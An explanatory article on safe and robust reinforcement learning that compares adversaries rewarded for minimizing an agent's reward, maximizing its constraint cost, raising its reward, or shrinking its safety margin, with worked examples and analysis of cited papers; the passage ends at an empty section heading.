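# Cost-Maximizing and Reward-Minimizing Adversaries in Safe Reinforcement Learning

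## What is an adversary in safe reinforcement learning, and what can it be rewarded for?

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent acts in an environment, usually a simulated one, and receives a numerical reward for the outcome. A training algorithm adjusts the agent so that high-reward behaviour becomes more frequent. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second signal that measures harm and a limit on how much harm the agent may cause. Robust reinforcement learning adds an adversary that disturbs the agent, within fixed bounds, during training or testing. Researchers who want an agent that is both safe and robust must decide what to reward the adversary for, and they have proposed several answers.

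### Reward, cost and the limit

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function $P(s' \mid s, a)$ that gives the probability of landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, a reward function $r$, a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A policy $\pi$ is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. For the half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that appears in many experiments, the state is a list of 17 numbers such as joint angles and velocities, the action drives six joints, and the reward grows with forward speed. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected discounted reward:

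$$J_r(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

A designer could fold safety into $r$ by subtracting a penalty for each dangerous event. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei) gives two reasons not to. First, nobody can work out in advance which penalty will produce the wanted level of safety. If it is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. Second, a fixed penalty doesn't keep the agent safe during training, even if the final policy is fine. The paper adds that safety requirements tend to saturate. Once hazards are rare enough, making them rarer is of little use, and a limit captures this in a way that a weighted sum doesn't.

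The constrained Markov decision process therefore keeps the two signals apart. Beside the reward it has a cost function $c$, which is zero on an ordinary step and positive when the agent breaks a constraint, and a cost limit $d$, which a person chooses. With $J_c(\pi)$ for the expected discounted cost, defined just like $J_r$, the problem is

$$\max_{\pi} J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d.$$

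In Ray and colleagues' Safety Gym benchmark, the cost is 1 on any step where the robot does something unsafe, such as driving into a hazard zone or knocking a vase, and 0 otherwise. Their experiments add up cost over an episode without discounting, so a limit of 25 would allow an average of 25 unsafe steps per episode. Reducing cost also reduced reward. Relative to a baseline of 1.0 for standard proximal policy optimization (PPO), which ignores cost, a constrained version of PPO averaged 0.026 for excess cost and 0.24 for reward over 18 environments.

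The limit applies to average cost, so a policy can meet it and still have some episodes with very high cost. Li, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dual Robustness*, call this standard trajectory safety and contrast it with stepwise safety, a stricter standard that requires every state the agent visits to be safe. They define stepwise safety using a safety margin $h$, a function of the state that is at least zero when the state is safe and negative when it is not. A violation is an expected cost above $d$ under trajectory safety, and a single step into an unsafe state under stepwise safety.

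### How a constrained agent learns

Most of the experiments on safe reinforcement learning use some form of the Lagrangian method, which turns the constrained problem into an unconstrained one by putting a price on cost. The price is the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, and the objective becomes

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0} \max_{\pi} \; J_r(\pi) - \lambda \left(J_c(\pi) - d\right).$$

Training alternates between two updates. The algorithm first runs the current policy, estimates its reward and cost, and improves the policy on reward minus $\lambda$ times cost. Then, more slowly, it adjusts the price:

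$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_c - d)\right)$$

Here $\eta$ is a small step size. With $d = 25$ and $\eta = 0.01$, a policy with an average cost of 60 raises $\lambda$ by 0.35, so unsafe steps are penalized more in the next round. A policy with an average cost of 10 lowers $\lambda$ by 0.15, so the agent can take more risks. Taking the maximum with zero keeps $\lambda$ from becoming negative, which would reward unsafe behaviour.

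This rule's weakness is that it responds to accumulated excess. The penalty weight keeps rising while cost is above the limit and is still high after cost has come down, so the policy becomes overcautious, the weight falls, and cost rises again. A common repair makes the weight also respond to the current excess and its rate of change, as an industrial PID controller does, but this is not reliable either. *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez et al., 2025) compared the two rules on eight tasks and found that neither was best throughout. In one task, a simple robot drives to a series of goals past hazards, with a cost limit of 10. The plain rule ended with a reward of 6.6 and a cost of 9.1, while the PID rule ended with a reward of 22.3 and a cost of 27.5, nearly three times the limit. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement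 Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) still lists oscillation and frequent violations among the faults of existing Lagrangian methods, and reports that its own controller cuts violations by up to 74%. A nominally safe agent may therefore exceed its limit without any adversary, so a fair test has to report its undisturbed cost as well.

Even when the method works perfectly, it leaves little room for error. *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) calls a policy "tempting" if it earns more reward than the best policy within the cost limit $d$. Every tempting policy must exceed the limit, since otherwise it would be the best permitted policy. Where tempting policies exist, Liu and colleagues prove, for a slightly enlarged class of policies, that the best permitted policy has an expected cost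 of exactly $d$, so any increase in its cost breaks the limit.

### Training as a game

The case for an adversary comes from robotics. Engineers train policies in simulators, where falls are free, and then run them in a world whose friction, masses and sensors differ from the simulated ones. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, observed that a modelling error acts on a robot much like an extra force: unexpectedly high friction, for example, is a push against the direction of motion wherever the robot touches the ground. Trying every possible force is hopeless, so they trained a second policy to find the damaging ones. At each step both policies see the state, the agent picks its action, the adversary picks a force, and the simulator moves on. The agent receives $r_t$ and the adversary receives $-r_t$. Training improves the agent for a while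 with the adversary frozen, then the adversary with the agent frozen, and repeats. This aims at the solution of

$$\max_{\pi} \min_{\nu} J_r(\pi, \nu),$$

where $\nu$ is the adversary's policy.

Jun Morimoto and Kenji Doya had already set a "disturbing" agent against a control agent in 2000, in a game taken from H∞ control, a branch of control theory that designs controllers for the worst disturbance within some bound. Pinto and colleagues added deep neural networks and harder simulated bodies. They trained 50 policies per task, and on the four tasks hard enough to tell the methods apart, the average policy trained against an adversary earned more reward than the average ordinary one, even with no disturbance at test time. Among the best runs, those trained against an adversary scored higher on the half-cheetah (5,444 against 5,093) and a two-legged walker (5,854 against 5,418), but slightly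 lower on a hopping robot and a swimming one.

Giving the adversary the negated reward was natural because these tasks had only one signal, and whatever went wrong for the robot showed up in it. Pinto and colleagues describe their adversary as earning reward only for the agent's failure, then implement it with $-r$. The two descriptions are equivalent in a task where failure just means a low score. The choice also makes the game zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. Zero-sum games have a well-developed theory, and in particular, the order of the maximum and the minimum does not change the value at equilibrium. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) still defines the adversary's reward as the negative of the agent's.

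With a second signal, the two descriptions are no longer equivalent. Liu and colleagues use the example of a car that is rewarded for reaching its goal quickly and constrained not to hit anything. Driving slowly and crashing are both failures, but only crashing is a safety failure, and an adversary with $-r$ as its reward has no information to distinguish them.

### Where the adversary acts, and how hard

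The adversary needs some way to interfere. Researchers use four main channels:

- Observations. The adversary replaces the true state $s$ with a false reading $\tilde{s}$, as a faulty sensor would. The agent chooses its action from $\tilde{s}$ while the world stays in $s$.
- Actions. The agent chooses $a$ and the environment carries out a slightly different $a'$. In the driving example of Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, a survey of the field, the car steers at a somewhat different angle from the one that the policy chose.
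- External forces. The adversary has an input of its own, such as the push on the hopping robot's foot in the experiments of Pinto and colleagues, and the next state depends on both inputs.
- Transition dynamics. The adversary changes the physics or the surroundings: a heavier body, a more slippery floor, faster traffic. Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Gymnasium*, a benchmark with over sixty tasks, give the case of a robot whose torso length shifts from 0.3 to 0.5.

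The boundaries between types of attack are a matter of convention. Gu and colleagues group forces and changed physics together as disruption of the environment. Schott and colleagues also include altered actions, because all three look the same to the agent, which takes the same action in the same state and gets a different result.

Attacks on observations differ from other attacks because a false reading does harm only by getting the agent to choose a worse action. A policy that does the same thing whatever it sees is immune. More generally, the harm that Liu and colleagues can prove possible shrinks as the policy becomes less sensitive to small changes in its input. A shove moves the robot whatever the policy does, so a result about false readings may not carry over to forces, even if the adversary has the same objective in both cases.

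Every channel also needs a bound, the perturbation size $\varepsilon$. For observations, the usual rule is $\|\tilde{s} - s\|_p \le \varepsilon$, which keeps the false reading $\tilde{s}$ within distance $\varepsilon$ of the true reading $s$ in the $\ell_p$ norm. Liu and colleagues let each component of the observation shift by at most 0.05 for a simulated car, and by 0.025 for a drone and a four-legged robot. Pinto and colleagues bound the size of the force. These bounds are not comparable across channels or tasks, and "worst case" always means the worst case within the bound. Pinto and colleagues found that very large forces make learning unstable, and an unreasonably strong adversary can stop any agent from doing its task. Schott and colleagues describe an extreme case in which an agent that must cope with every conceivable environment ends up choosing its actions uniformly at random.

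Gu and colleagues' benchmark also offers random noise in every channel. The noise is a useful comparison, but it isn't chosen to serve any objective, so the damage it does depends on chance.

### Testing a policy and training one

Researchers use adversaries in two ways. One is to attack a trained policy, which stays frozen while the adversary searches for the perturbations that best serve its objective. The experimenter records the effect on reward and cost. Some attacks need full access to the policy's neural network to compute which small change to the input matters most, while others learn from interaction alone. An attack can prove that a policy is breakable. If it finds nothing, the policy may be sound, the search may have been weak, or the adversary's objective may have targeted the wrong kind of damage.

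In adversarial training, the policy learns while the adversary interferes. A constrained agent tries to maximize reward under disturbance while keeping cost under disturbance within $d$. A typical loop, used by Liu and colleagues, collects experience with the adversary active, runs an ordinary safe-learning update on that experience, and then updates the adversary. With a Lagrangian learner, the policy, the multiplier and the adversary all change at once, which can make training unstable. Liu and colleagues start with a small $\varepsilon$ and increase it gradually, because a strong adversary at the start can keep the agent from exploring.

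An objective that is good for one of these uses need not be good for the other. A learner that can't find a good response to the most destructive attack may learn little from it. Pinto and colleagues tested their finished policies by training a fresh adversary against each one, and they note that their method did well because it had met similar adversaries in training. Such a test gives less evidence about how the policies handle other kinds of disturbance.

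### Four objectives

Once the channel, the bound and the use are fixed, what remains is the quantity that the adversary optimizes. Four choices matter for safe reinforcement learning:

- A reward-minimizing adversary chooses perturbations that make the agent's total reward as low as possible.
- A cost-maximizing adversary chooses perturbations that make the agent's total safety cost as high as possible.
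- A reward-maximizing adversary raises the agent's reward, in order to lure it past the constraint and into the behaviour of a tempting policy.
- A margin-minimizing adversary brings the agent as close to an unsafe state as it can, or as far into one, as measured by the safety margin $h$.

Schott and colleagues call an adversary untargeted if it aims at bad performance in general, and targeted if it has a specially designed reward, such as one for crashing a car. Some adversaries have no long-run goal. They pick whichever false reading most changes the agent's choice of action at that moment, without considering what happens afterward.

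The word "cost" causes a good deal of confusion in this literature because it has two meanings. In safe reinforcement learning, it means only $c$, the separate signal that is positive when the agent breaks a constraint. Control theorists traditionally use it for the whole performance objective they minimize, roughly the negative of reward. Lee and Lee (2025), in *Robust Deterministic Policy Gradient for Disturbance Attenuation*, train a controller for a quadrotor drone as a game in which the user minimizes the cost and the adversary maximizes it. Schott and colleagues similarly write adversarial training as minimizing the largest "expected cost". Neither group means a safety signal, so in safe reinforcement learning terms Lee and Lee's adversary is a reward-minimizing one.

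## Why can the disturbance that costs the most reward leave safety untouched?

A reward-minimizing adversary ranks disturbances by a single number, the agent's total reward. Where safety has its own signal, the disturbance at the bottom of that ranking may do no harm at all. The argument goes like this:

1. The adversary's objective contains reward and nothing else.
2. The agent can lose reward without adding cost. A car can crawl, stall or take the long way round and never hit anything.
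3. Of all the disturbances within the bound, the one that loses the most reward works in one of these harmless ways.
4. Some other disturbance within the bound pushes cost above the limit.

If all four hold, a policy can stay within its safety limit under the adversary's worst attack and still be unsafe. The disturbance that lowers reward the most is not always harmless, so this has to be tested for each task. If steering a car into a wall lowers its reward the most, a reward-minimizing adversary will do that. But in some of the tasks that researchers use, the disturbance does leave cost within the limit. When Liu and colleagues ran a reward-minimizing attack on ordinarily trained policies in four simulated tasks, average cost stayed at or below 1.17 against a limit of 5.

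### Three winds

Suppose a car drives itself along a straight road. It earns reward for the distance it covers and incurs a cost of 1 for every step it spends over the speed limit or outside its lane. The cost limit is 5. The car's policy is already trained and stays fixed. An adversary can send one of three equally strong winds. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Disturbance | Reward R | Cost C | R − λC at λ = 1 | at λ = 2.5 | at λ = 5 |
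|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Headwind | 60 | 0 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Crosswind | 95 | 8 | 87 | 75 | 55 |
| Tailwind | 110 | 20 | 90 | 60 | 10 |

The reward-minimizing adversary picks the headwind, which slows the car to a crawl and lowers its reward by 40 points, but the car breaks no rule. The cost-maximizing adversary picks the tailwind, which keeps the car over the speed limit for 20 steps, four times what the cost limit allows. The reward-maximizing adversary also picks the tailwind, because a speeding car covers more road. A margin-minimizing adversary would need the smallest safety margin on each drive, which the table doesn't include.

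Testing this car only against the reward-minimizing adversary would show a 40% drop in reward and no violations. None of the adversaries picks the crosswind, although it also makes the car break the limit and lowers the reward by only 5 points.

### An adversary that weighs both signals

An obvious fix is to give the adversary both the reward and the cost. A Lagrangian agent already trains on the penalized reward $r - \lambda c$ of *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018), and the adversary could minimize its total, $R - \lambda C$.

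In the last three columns of the table, the headwind scores 60 for every $\lambda$ because it causes no cost. The tailwind scores $110 - 20\lambda$, which drops below 60 only when $\lambda$ is above 2.5. When $\lambda$ is below 2.5, the adversary that weighs both signals therefore chooses the headwind, as the reward-minimizing one does.

An adversary that minimizes reward minus $\lambda$ times cost never picks the crosswind. The crosswind's score, $95 - 8\lambda$, is lower than the tailwind's only when $\lambda$ is below 1.25 and lower than the headwind's only when $\lambda$ is above 4.375, so no $\lambda$ makes it the lowest of the three. Any weighted sum of reward and cost has this limitation. On a straight line from the headwind (cost 0, reward 60) to the tailwind (cost 20, reward 110), a cost of 8 corresponds to a reward of 80. The adversary will therefore pick a disturbance with a cost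 of 8 only if it leaves the car with a reward below 80, and the crosswind leaves it with 95.

The multiplier makes things worse, though I derive this from the update rule for $\lambda$ and not from an experiment. Suppose training starts with $\lambda = 1$. The adversary sends the headwind, and the car's cost is 0, which is 5 below the limit. With a step size of 0.01, each update lowers $\lambda$ by 0.05, so $\lambda$ reaches zero after 20 updates and the adversary's objective becomes reward alone. The multiplier can rise only if the adversary pushes the cost above the limit, which it will do only if the multiplier is already high. If $\lambda$ had started at 3, the adversary would have sent the tailwind, the cost of 20 would have raised $\lambda$ by 0.15 per update, and the adversary would have stayed with the tailwind. With a fixed policy, the starting value of $\lambda$ therefore determines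 which wind the adversary sends.

The adversary's choice of wind can change during training. As the agent learns to brake in a tailwind, its cost falls, then $\lambda$ falls, and the adversary may drift back to the headwind. The update rule does not determine whether the agent will still brake in a tailwind after that.

### Tempting policies

In the table, the wind that causes the largest violation of the limit also produces the most reward. Liu and colleagues give a general reason to expect this when the agent is a good one, based on tempting policies, which earn more reward than the best policy within the cost limit. One of their simulated tasks rewards a robot for running around a circle but confines it to a region narrower than the circle. A policy that takes the robot outside the region can follow the circle more closely and earn more reward, so it is tempting.

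Write $\pi^*$ for the best permitted policy. Their Lemma 1 is the fact, already noted, that every tempting policy breaks the limit.

Lemma 2, that $\pi^*$ has an expected cost of exactly $d$ where tempting policies exist, takes a longer proof. Suppose instead that it had some cost to spare. Take any tempting policy $\pi'$ and toss a biased coin at the start of each episode. With probability $\alpha$ the agent follows $\pi'$ to the end, and otherwise it follows $\pi^*$, where

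$$\alpha = \frac{d - J_c(\pi^*)}{J_c(\pi') - J_c(\pi^*)}.$$

The weight $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1 because $J_c(\pi') > d$. The mixture's expected cost is $\alpha J_c(\pi') + (1-\alpha) J_c(\pi^*) = d$, so it is permitted. Its expected reward is the average of the two policies' rewards with the same weights. Since $\pi'$ earns more than $\pi^*$, the mixture does too, so $\pi^*$ is not the best permitted policy.

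Suppose the car could also speed on a still day, for a reward of 110 and a cost of 20. The careful policy has a reward of 100 and a cost of 0, which leaves 5 units of cost to spare, so the mixture speeds with probability $\alpha = 5/20 = 0.25$. Its expected reward is 102.5 and its expected cost is 5. On average, three drives in four have a cost of 0 and one has a cost of 20.

The lemma uses an enlarged class of policies because an ordinary policy depends only on the current state, not on the earlier coin toss. Liu and colleagues therefore give the policy an extra bit that is set at the start of the episode and stays fixed. They add that most environments don't need this bit, because the achievable pairs of reward and cost form a connected set, so some ordinary policy has a cost exactly at the limit. This is weaker than what the lemma needs, because connectedness guarantees that a policy with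 a cost of $d$ exists, but not that it has the highest reward.

When an adversary falsifies the observations of $\pi^*$, the agent behaves like some other policy acting on the true observations. If that other policy earns more reward than $\pi^*$, it is tempting, and by Lemma 1 it breaks the cost limit. The paper's Proposition 1 therefore states that an adversary that succeeds in raising the reward of $\pi^*$ always breaks the constraint, even though it ignores cost. Such an attack is also hard to notice, because speed and progress towards a goal are easy to monitor, whereas a collision signal may not change until the collision.

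The proposition leaves open how large the violation is. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, recall a known property of constrained Markov decision processes, strong duality, and a lower bound follows from it. There is a price $\lambda^*$ at which no policy scores higher than $J_r(\pi^*)$ on $J_r - \lambda^*(J_c - d)$. Rearranging gives

$$J_c(\pi) - d \;\ge\; \frac{J_r(\pi) - J_r(\pi^*)}{\lambda^*}.$$

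For the car, speeding adds 10 to the reward and 20 to the cost, so $\lambda^* = 0.5$. A policy that earns 110 is 7.5 above 102.5, the highest reward possible within the cost limit, so it must exceed the limit by at least $7.5/0.5 = 15$. Speeding exceeds it by exactly 15. When a little extra cost brings a lot of reward, $\lambda^*$ is large, and a policy may gain a lot of reward while exceeding the limit only slightly.

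### What the proposition needs

Proposition 1 compares policies in one unchanged environment. False observations leave the environment unchanged, and so do altered actions, since the agent and the alteration together amount to another policy. Wind, however, changes the environment. A tailwind could easily raise the car's reward from 100 to 105 without pushing it past the speed limit, and Proposition 1 doesn't rule this out. The tailwind in the table pushes the car past the limit because the example assumes it does.

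The victim must also be close to the best permitted policy. If the best permitted reward is 102.5 and an overly cautious car earns 80, an attack can add 20 points and the car will still earn less than a safe policy could. Lemma 1 then does not apply. Many trained policies fall short of the best permitted policy in this way. By Lemma 2, the best policy would use the whole cost allowance. Liu and colleagues trained their policies with a cost limit of 5, but in four of the six tasks the ordinary policies had an average undisturbed cost between 0 and 1.32. In the other two, the averages were 4.47 and 4.55.

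A conservative policy can gain reward safely. When a car trained against reward-maximizing attacks faced such an attack, its reward rose from 498 to 552, and its average cost was 0.04. The ordinary car earned 561 at a cost of 0.16 without any disturbance, so a safe policy could still reach a reward of 552.

The perturbation also has to be large enough. The proposition assumes a perturbation set that lets the adversary raise the reward above that of $\pi^*$, but gives no way to tell in advance whether a particular $\varepsilon$ is enough. For the ordinary running car, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.05 was plenty. The attack raised its reward from 561 to 625 and its cost from almost nothing to 184.

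Lemma 1 does not show that losing reward is safe, because it covers only policies that earn more than $\pi^*$. A car that earns 60, which is below that level, may be crawling along in its lane or lying in a ditch. The task determines which outcome a reward-minimizing adversary causes.

### When the two worst cases coincide

The reward-minimizing and cost-maximizing adversaries choose the same disturbance whenever the one that leaves the least reward also causes the most cost. This happens, for instance, if reward under disturbance always falls as cost rises.

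Even in a task without tempting policies, the disturbance that lowers reward the most can differ from the one that raises cost the most. The survey *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022) points out that such a task reduces to ordinary reinforcement learning, because the policy with the highest reward already respects the cost limit. No false observation can then raise that policy's reward, so a reward-maximizing adversary is useless. But this result covers only the highest-reward policy. For example, a headwind can still reduce reward the most while a shove into a wall raises cost the most. Tasks without tempting policies are also rarer than Liu and colleagues suggest. They claim that a cost limit above the largest one-step cost guarantees that a task has no tempting policies. With a discount factor of 0.995, though, total cost can reach 200 times the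 largest one-step cost, and only a limit that high gives the guarantee.

If the designer subtracts $p$ from the reward for each unit of cost, the reward-minimizing adversary has a reason to cause violations. In the wind example, as with $\lambda$, it switches to the tailwind once $p$ exceeds 2.5.

Massiani and colleagues prove that a finite penalty can make reward and safety agree for the agent. They subtract $p$ from the reward when the system enters a failure state. If every state from which failure is unavoidable leads to failure within some time $T_f$, then for any penalty above a threshold $p^*$, all optimal policies avoid failure wherever they can and are also the best of the safe policies. The threshold increases with the reward an agent can still collect once failure is unavoidable, and decreases as staying safe becomes more valuable. It is also proportional to $1/\gamma^{T_f}$, because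 the agent discounts the delayed penalty. With a $T_f$ of 100 steps, this factor is about 2.7 for a discount factor of 0.99 and about 38,000 for 0.9.

The shape of the reward matters just as much. In one of their examples, a robot gets a reward of −1 per unit of time on a shelf and +1 per unit of time while falling, so without a penalty, driving off the edge earns it more reward. By their formula, with a discounting time constant of 1, the penalty has to exceed about 4.4 if the fall lasts one unit of time, and about 39 if it lasts three. In a satellite example, a reward of 1 for being near the target position at any speed needs a penalty of 111, because the satellite also receives that reward in states from which a crash is certain. If the satellite is rewarded only for resting at the target, any penalty above zero is enough.

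This theorem is about the agent's best policy, and the adversary's choice has a separate threshold. If the car can speed on a still day for 110 points and a cost of 20, a penalty above 0.5 makes it prefer the careful policy. The adversary doesn't switch to causing violations until the penalty reaches 2.5. Between those two values, the undisturbed car behaves well and its designer has good reason to think the penalty works, while the reward-minimizing adversary still sends the headwind.

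The theorem also requires zero tolerance for failure. With a limit of 5, the best permitted policy is the mixture that speeds on one drive in four. The car speeds on every drive if the penalty is below 0.5 and never speeds if it is above 0.5. At exactly 0.5 every mixture scores 100, so the best permitted policy ties with one that always speeds. Massiani and colleagues make the same point with a two-state example, and conclude that penalties alone are ill-suited to tasks that allow some risk. Penalizing only the expected cost above the limit avoids the tie. But according to *CSPO* (2026), smooth penalties of this kind, such as quadratic ones, typically match the constrained problem exactly only as their weight goes to infinity, and large weights make training noisy and the agent overcautious.

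The proof assumes deterministic dynamics with no disturbance. Massiani and colleagues expect it to extend to disturbed systems if the designer uses the robust invariant set, the states from which some policy can stay safe forever under every allowed disturbance. If the disturbance is too strong for any such states to exist, they expect penalties to make the resulting policy worse.

When an episode ends at a safety violation, the agent loses the reward it could have earned in the remaining steps. In *Hopper*, a simulated task from the public library Gymnasium, a one-legged robot earns a fixed reward for each step in which it is "healthy", plus a reward for forward speed, minus a small penalty for large torques. By default, the episode ends when the robot falls, or after 1,000 steps if it doesn't. A robot that earns 3 points per step and falls at step 100 therefore finishes with about 300 points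 instead of 3,000, so knocking it over is an effective way for an adversary to lower its reward.

A gentler version, constraints as terminations, comes from *CaT* (2024), a method for training legged robots. Ending the episode at every violation gives the agent little to learn from, since it never sees how to recover. In *CaT*, a violation instead brings a probability $\delta$ of losing all future reward, and $\delta$ grows with the size of the violation. *Latent Conditioned Loco-Manipulation Using Motion Priors* (2025) writes the resulting return as

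$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \left(\prod_{t'=0}^{t} \gamma\,(1-\delta_{t'})\right) r_t\right].$$

A step with $\delta = 0.1$ multiplies all later reward by 0.9. Suppose each unit of cost in the wind example gives $\delta = 0.1$, and the violations all come at the start of the drive. The crosswind's 8 violations cut the car's 95 points to about 41, and the tailwind's 20 violations cut 110 points to about 13. Both are below the headwind's 60, and the reward-minimizing adversary picks the tailwind, as the cost-maximizing one does. If the violations come at the end of the drive, there is almost no reward left to lose, and the reward-minimizing adversary goes back to the headwind.

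The adversary's two objectives can also differ when a task has several constraints. *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Capture and Detumbling of Non-Cooperative Targets* (2026), which applies the method to spacecraft, explains that $\delta$ depends on the worst violation at each step, not the sum. Breaking a second, milder constraint at the same step therefore does not reduce the agent's return any further, but it would increase the objective of a cost-maximizing adversary that adds up all the costs.

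Termination can also encourage violations, since ending an episode cancels future penalties along with future rewards. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) considers a robot that earns a task reward minus a penalty for joint power. A violation raises $\delta$, which shrinks the penalty by the same factor as the reward, and the penalty disappears as $\delta$ approaches 1. The robot therefore gets whatever benefit led it to break the constraint and incurs a smaller power penalty. The paper's remedy is to make every reward term non-negative, so that low power use earns a bonus. If the terms can be negative, a violation may increase the agent's return, and a reward-minimizing adversary would then have a reason to keep the agent safe.

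**A task that consists of staying upright.** Gymnasium's *Inverted Pendulum* is a pole on a cart. The agent earns 1 for each step in which the pole is within 0.2 radians of vertical, and the episode ends when it tips further. If a fall at step $T$ has a cost of 1, then the discounted cost is $\gamma^T$ and the discounted reward is $(1-\gamma^T)/(1-\gamma)$. Provided that nothing but a fall ends the episode, this means

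$$J_r = \frac{1 - J_c}{1 - \gamma}.$$

Reward is a decreasing function of cost, so the two adversaries have the same objective. Without discounting, their objectives differ slightly, because a fall adds 1 to the cost no matter when it happens but reduces total reward more the earlier it happens.

Pinto and colleagues trained an adversary on this task using the negated reward, and it pushed in ways a safety tester would want. When the cart was still and the pole was already leaning, it pushed the pole further over. When the cart was moving fast with the pole vertical, it pushed in the direction of travel, so that the agent had to speed up to save the pole and risked running out of track. Pushing the other way would have been less effective, because the agent could have steadied the pole by slowing down. On the hopper, which also earns reward for forward speed, the adversary pushed against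 the robot's motion while it was in the air, which can lower reward without causing a fall.

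## How does an adversary rewarded for constraint cost work?

On the pole and the hopper, the reward happens to carry information about safety. Where it doesn't, the direct remedy is to make the safety signal itself the adversary's objective. Write $\pi \circ \nu$ for the policy $\pi$ acting on readings that the adversary $\nu$ has falsified. The cost-maximizing adversary of Liu and colleagues is then

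$$\nu_{\mathrm{MC}} = \arg\max_{\nu} J_c(\pi \circ \nu), \qquad \|\nu(s) - s\|_p \le \varepsilon \text{ for every } s.$$

Because the agent's policy stays frozen, the adversary has an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, in which its actions are false readings and its reward is the agent's cost. Liu and colleagues use this to prove that a best adversary exists and doesn't need to randomize, so it can use one fixed false reading per state.

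One could therefore train the adversary like any other agent, as *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) does. Its adversary learns to falsify a driving agent's observations so that the agent acts unsafely over several steps. But training an agent and an adversary in alternation doubles the computation and experience required, according to *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2022).

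### Searching with a cost critic

Liu and colleagues use a cheaper method, which needs a cost critic $Q_c^{\pi}(s,a)$. This is a neural network that predicts the total discounted cost if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows $\pi$ afterwards. At each step the adversary looks for the false reading whose resulting action has the highest predicted cost:

$$\nu_{\mathrm{MC}}(s) = \arg\max_{\|\tilde{s} - s\|_p \le \varepsilon} \; \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \tilde{s})}\left[Q_c^{\pi}(s, a)\right].$$

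The false reading $\tilde{s}$ enters only through the policy. The critic's own input is the true state $s$, because that is where the action will take effect. The search runs as follows:

1. Start with the true reading.
2. Feed the current reading to the policy, and feed the resulting action, with the true state, to the critic.
3. Compute how the predicted cost changes with each component of the reading, and move the reading a small step in the direction that raises it.
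4. If the reading has left the allowed range, move it back to the nearest point inside.
5. Repeat up to 200 times, stopping early if neither the reading nor the prediction is still changing.

Liu and colleagues report that this takes less than 10 milliseconds. To get the other adversaries, one changes only the critic or the direction of the search:

| Adversary | Critic | Direction |
|---|---|---|
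| Reward-minimizing | Reward | Down |
| Reward-maximizing | Reward | Up |
| Cost-maximizing | Cost | Up |

The remaining combination, down on the cost critic, would make the agent safer.

Suppose a car has a speed limit of 10 metres per second, and its policy keeps it at 9 by setting acceleration to 9 minus the speed reading. The car is travelling at 9, and the adversary can shift the reading by 0.5. A reading of 8.5 makes the car speed up, and a reading of 9.5 makes it brake. Speeding up raises both predicted reward and predicted cost, so the reward-maximizing and cost-maximizing adversaries choose 8.5, while the reward-minimizing one chooses 9.5. If the car is also drifting towards the edge of its lane, the cost-maximizing adversary has a reason to falsify the lane position too, even though doing so may hardly affect predicted reward.

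The update formula in Liu and colleagues' appendix has the wrong sign. It subtracts the gradient, which would lower the value the attack is meant to raise. The same formula is correct in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020), because that attack is meant to lower reward. The error probably isn't in the code, since the reward-maximizing attack did raise the running car's reward.

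The search is even simpler when the adversary alters actions or applies forces. An adversary that alters actions can skip the policy and look for the action within $\varepsilon$ of the agent's choice that has the highest predicted cost. With forces, the critic needs the adversary's action $\bar{a}$ as a third input, and it needs training on experience in which forces occur. *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh, 2026) uses a transition function that takes the same third input.

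### Where the search falls short of the worst case

The critic $Q_c^{\pi}$ predicts the future cost if the agent receives true readings from the next step onward. The adversary attacks at every step, but it chooses each false reading as if it were the last. When a car is in the middle of a wide road, one wrong turn of the wheel is easy to correct, so the predicted cost is close to zero for every reading and gives the search little to go on, even though ten wrong turns in a row might put the car in the ditch.

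Liu and colleagues state that a policy that stays within the cost limit under the cost-maximizing adversary also stays within it under every other perturbation of the same size. This is true by definition for the exact maximizer. However, their proof that the critic search finds that maximizer replaces the cost predicted without further attacks with the cost under continued attack, and these are different quantities. The search also missed the maximum in an experiment on a four-legged robot rewarded for running, where it produced an average cost of 66 and the reward-maximizing search produced 121 with the same $\varepsilon$.

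The strength of the attack also depends on how good the critic is. Zhang and colleagues note that a badly trained critic gives the search no useful direction. They attacked a simulated humanoid trained with PPO, which earned a reward of 5,271 when undisturbed. An attack through PPO's own critic, which rates states and not actions, left the reward at 5,495. They then trained a new action critic on the frozen policy's behaviour and penalized it for reacting sharply to tiny changes in the action. The attack using this critic reduced the reward to 1,036. Liu and colleagues also use PPO, and they train separate action critics for reward and cost because their adversaries need them. They suggest that if one critic is more accurate, an adversary that combines the two should give it more weight.

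### A critic with the attack built in

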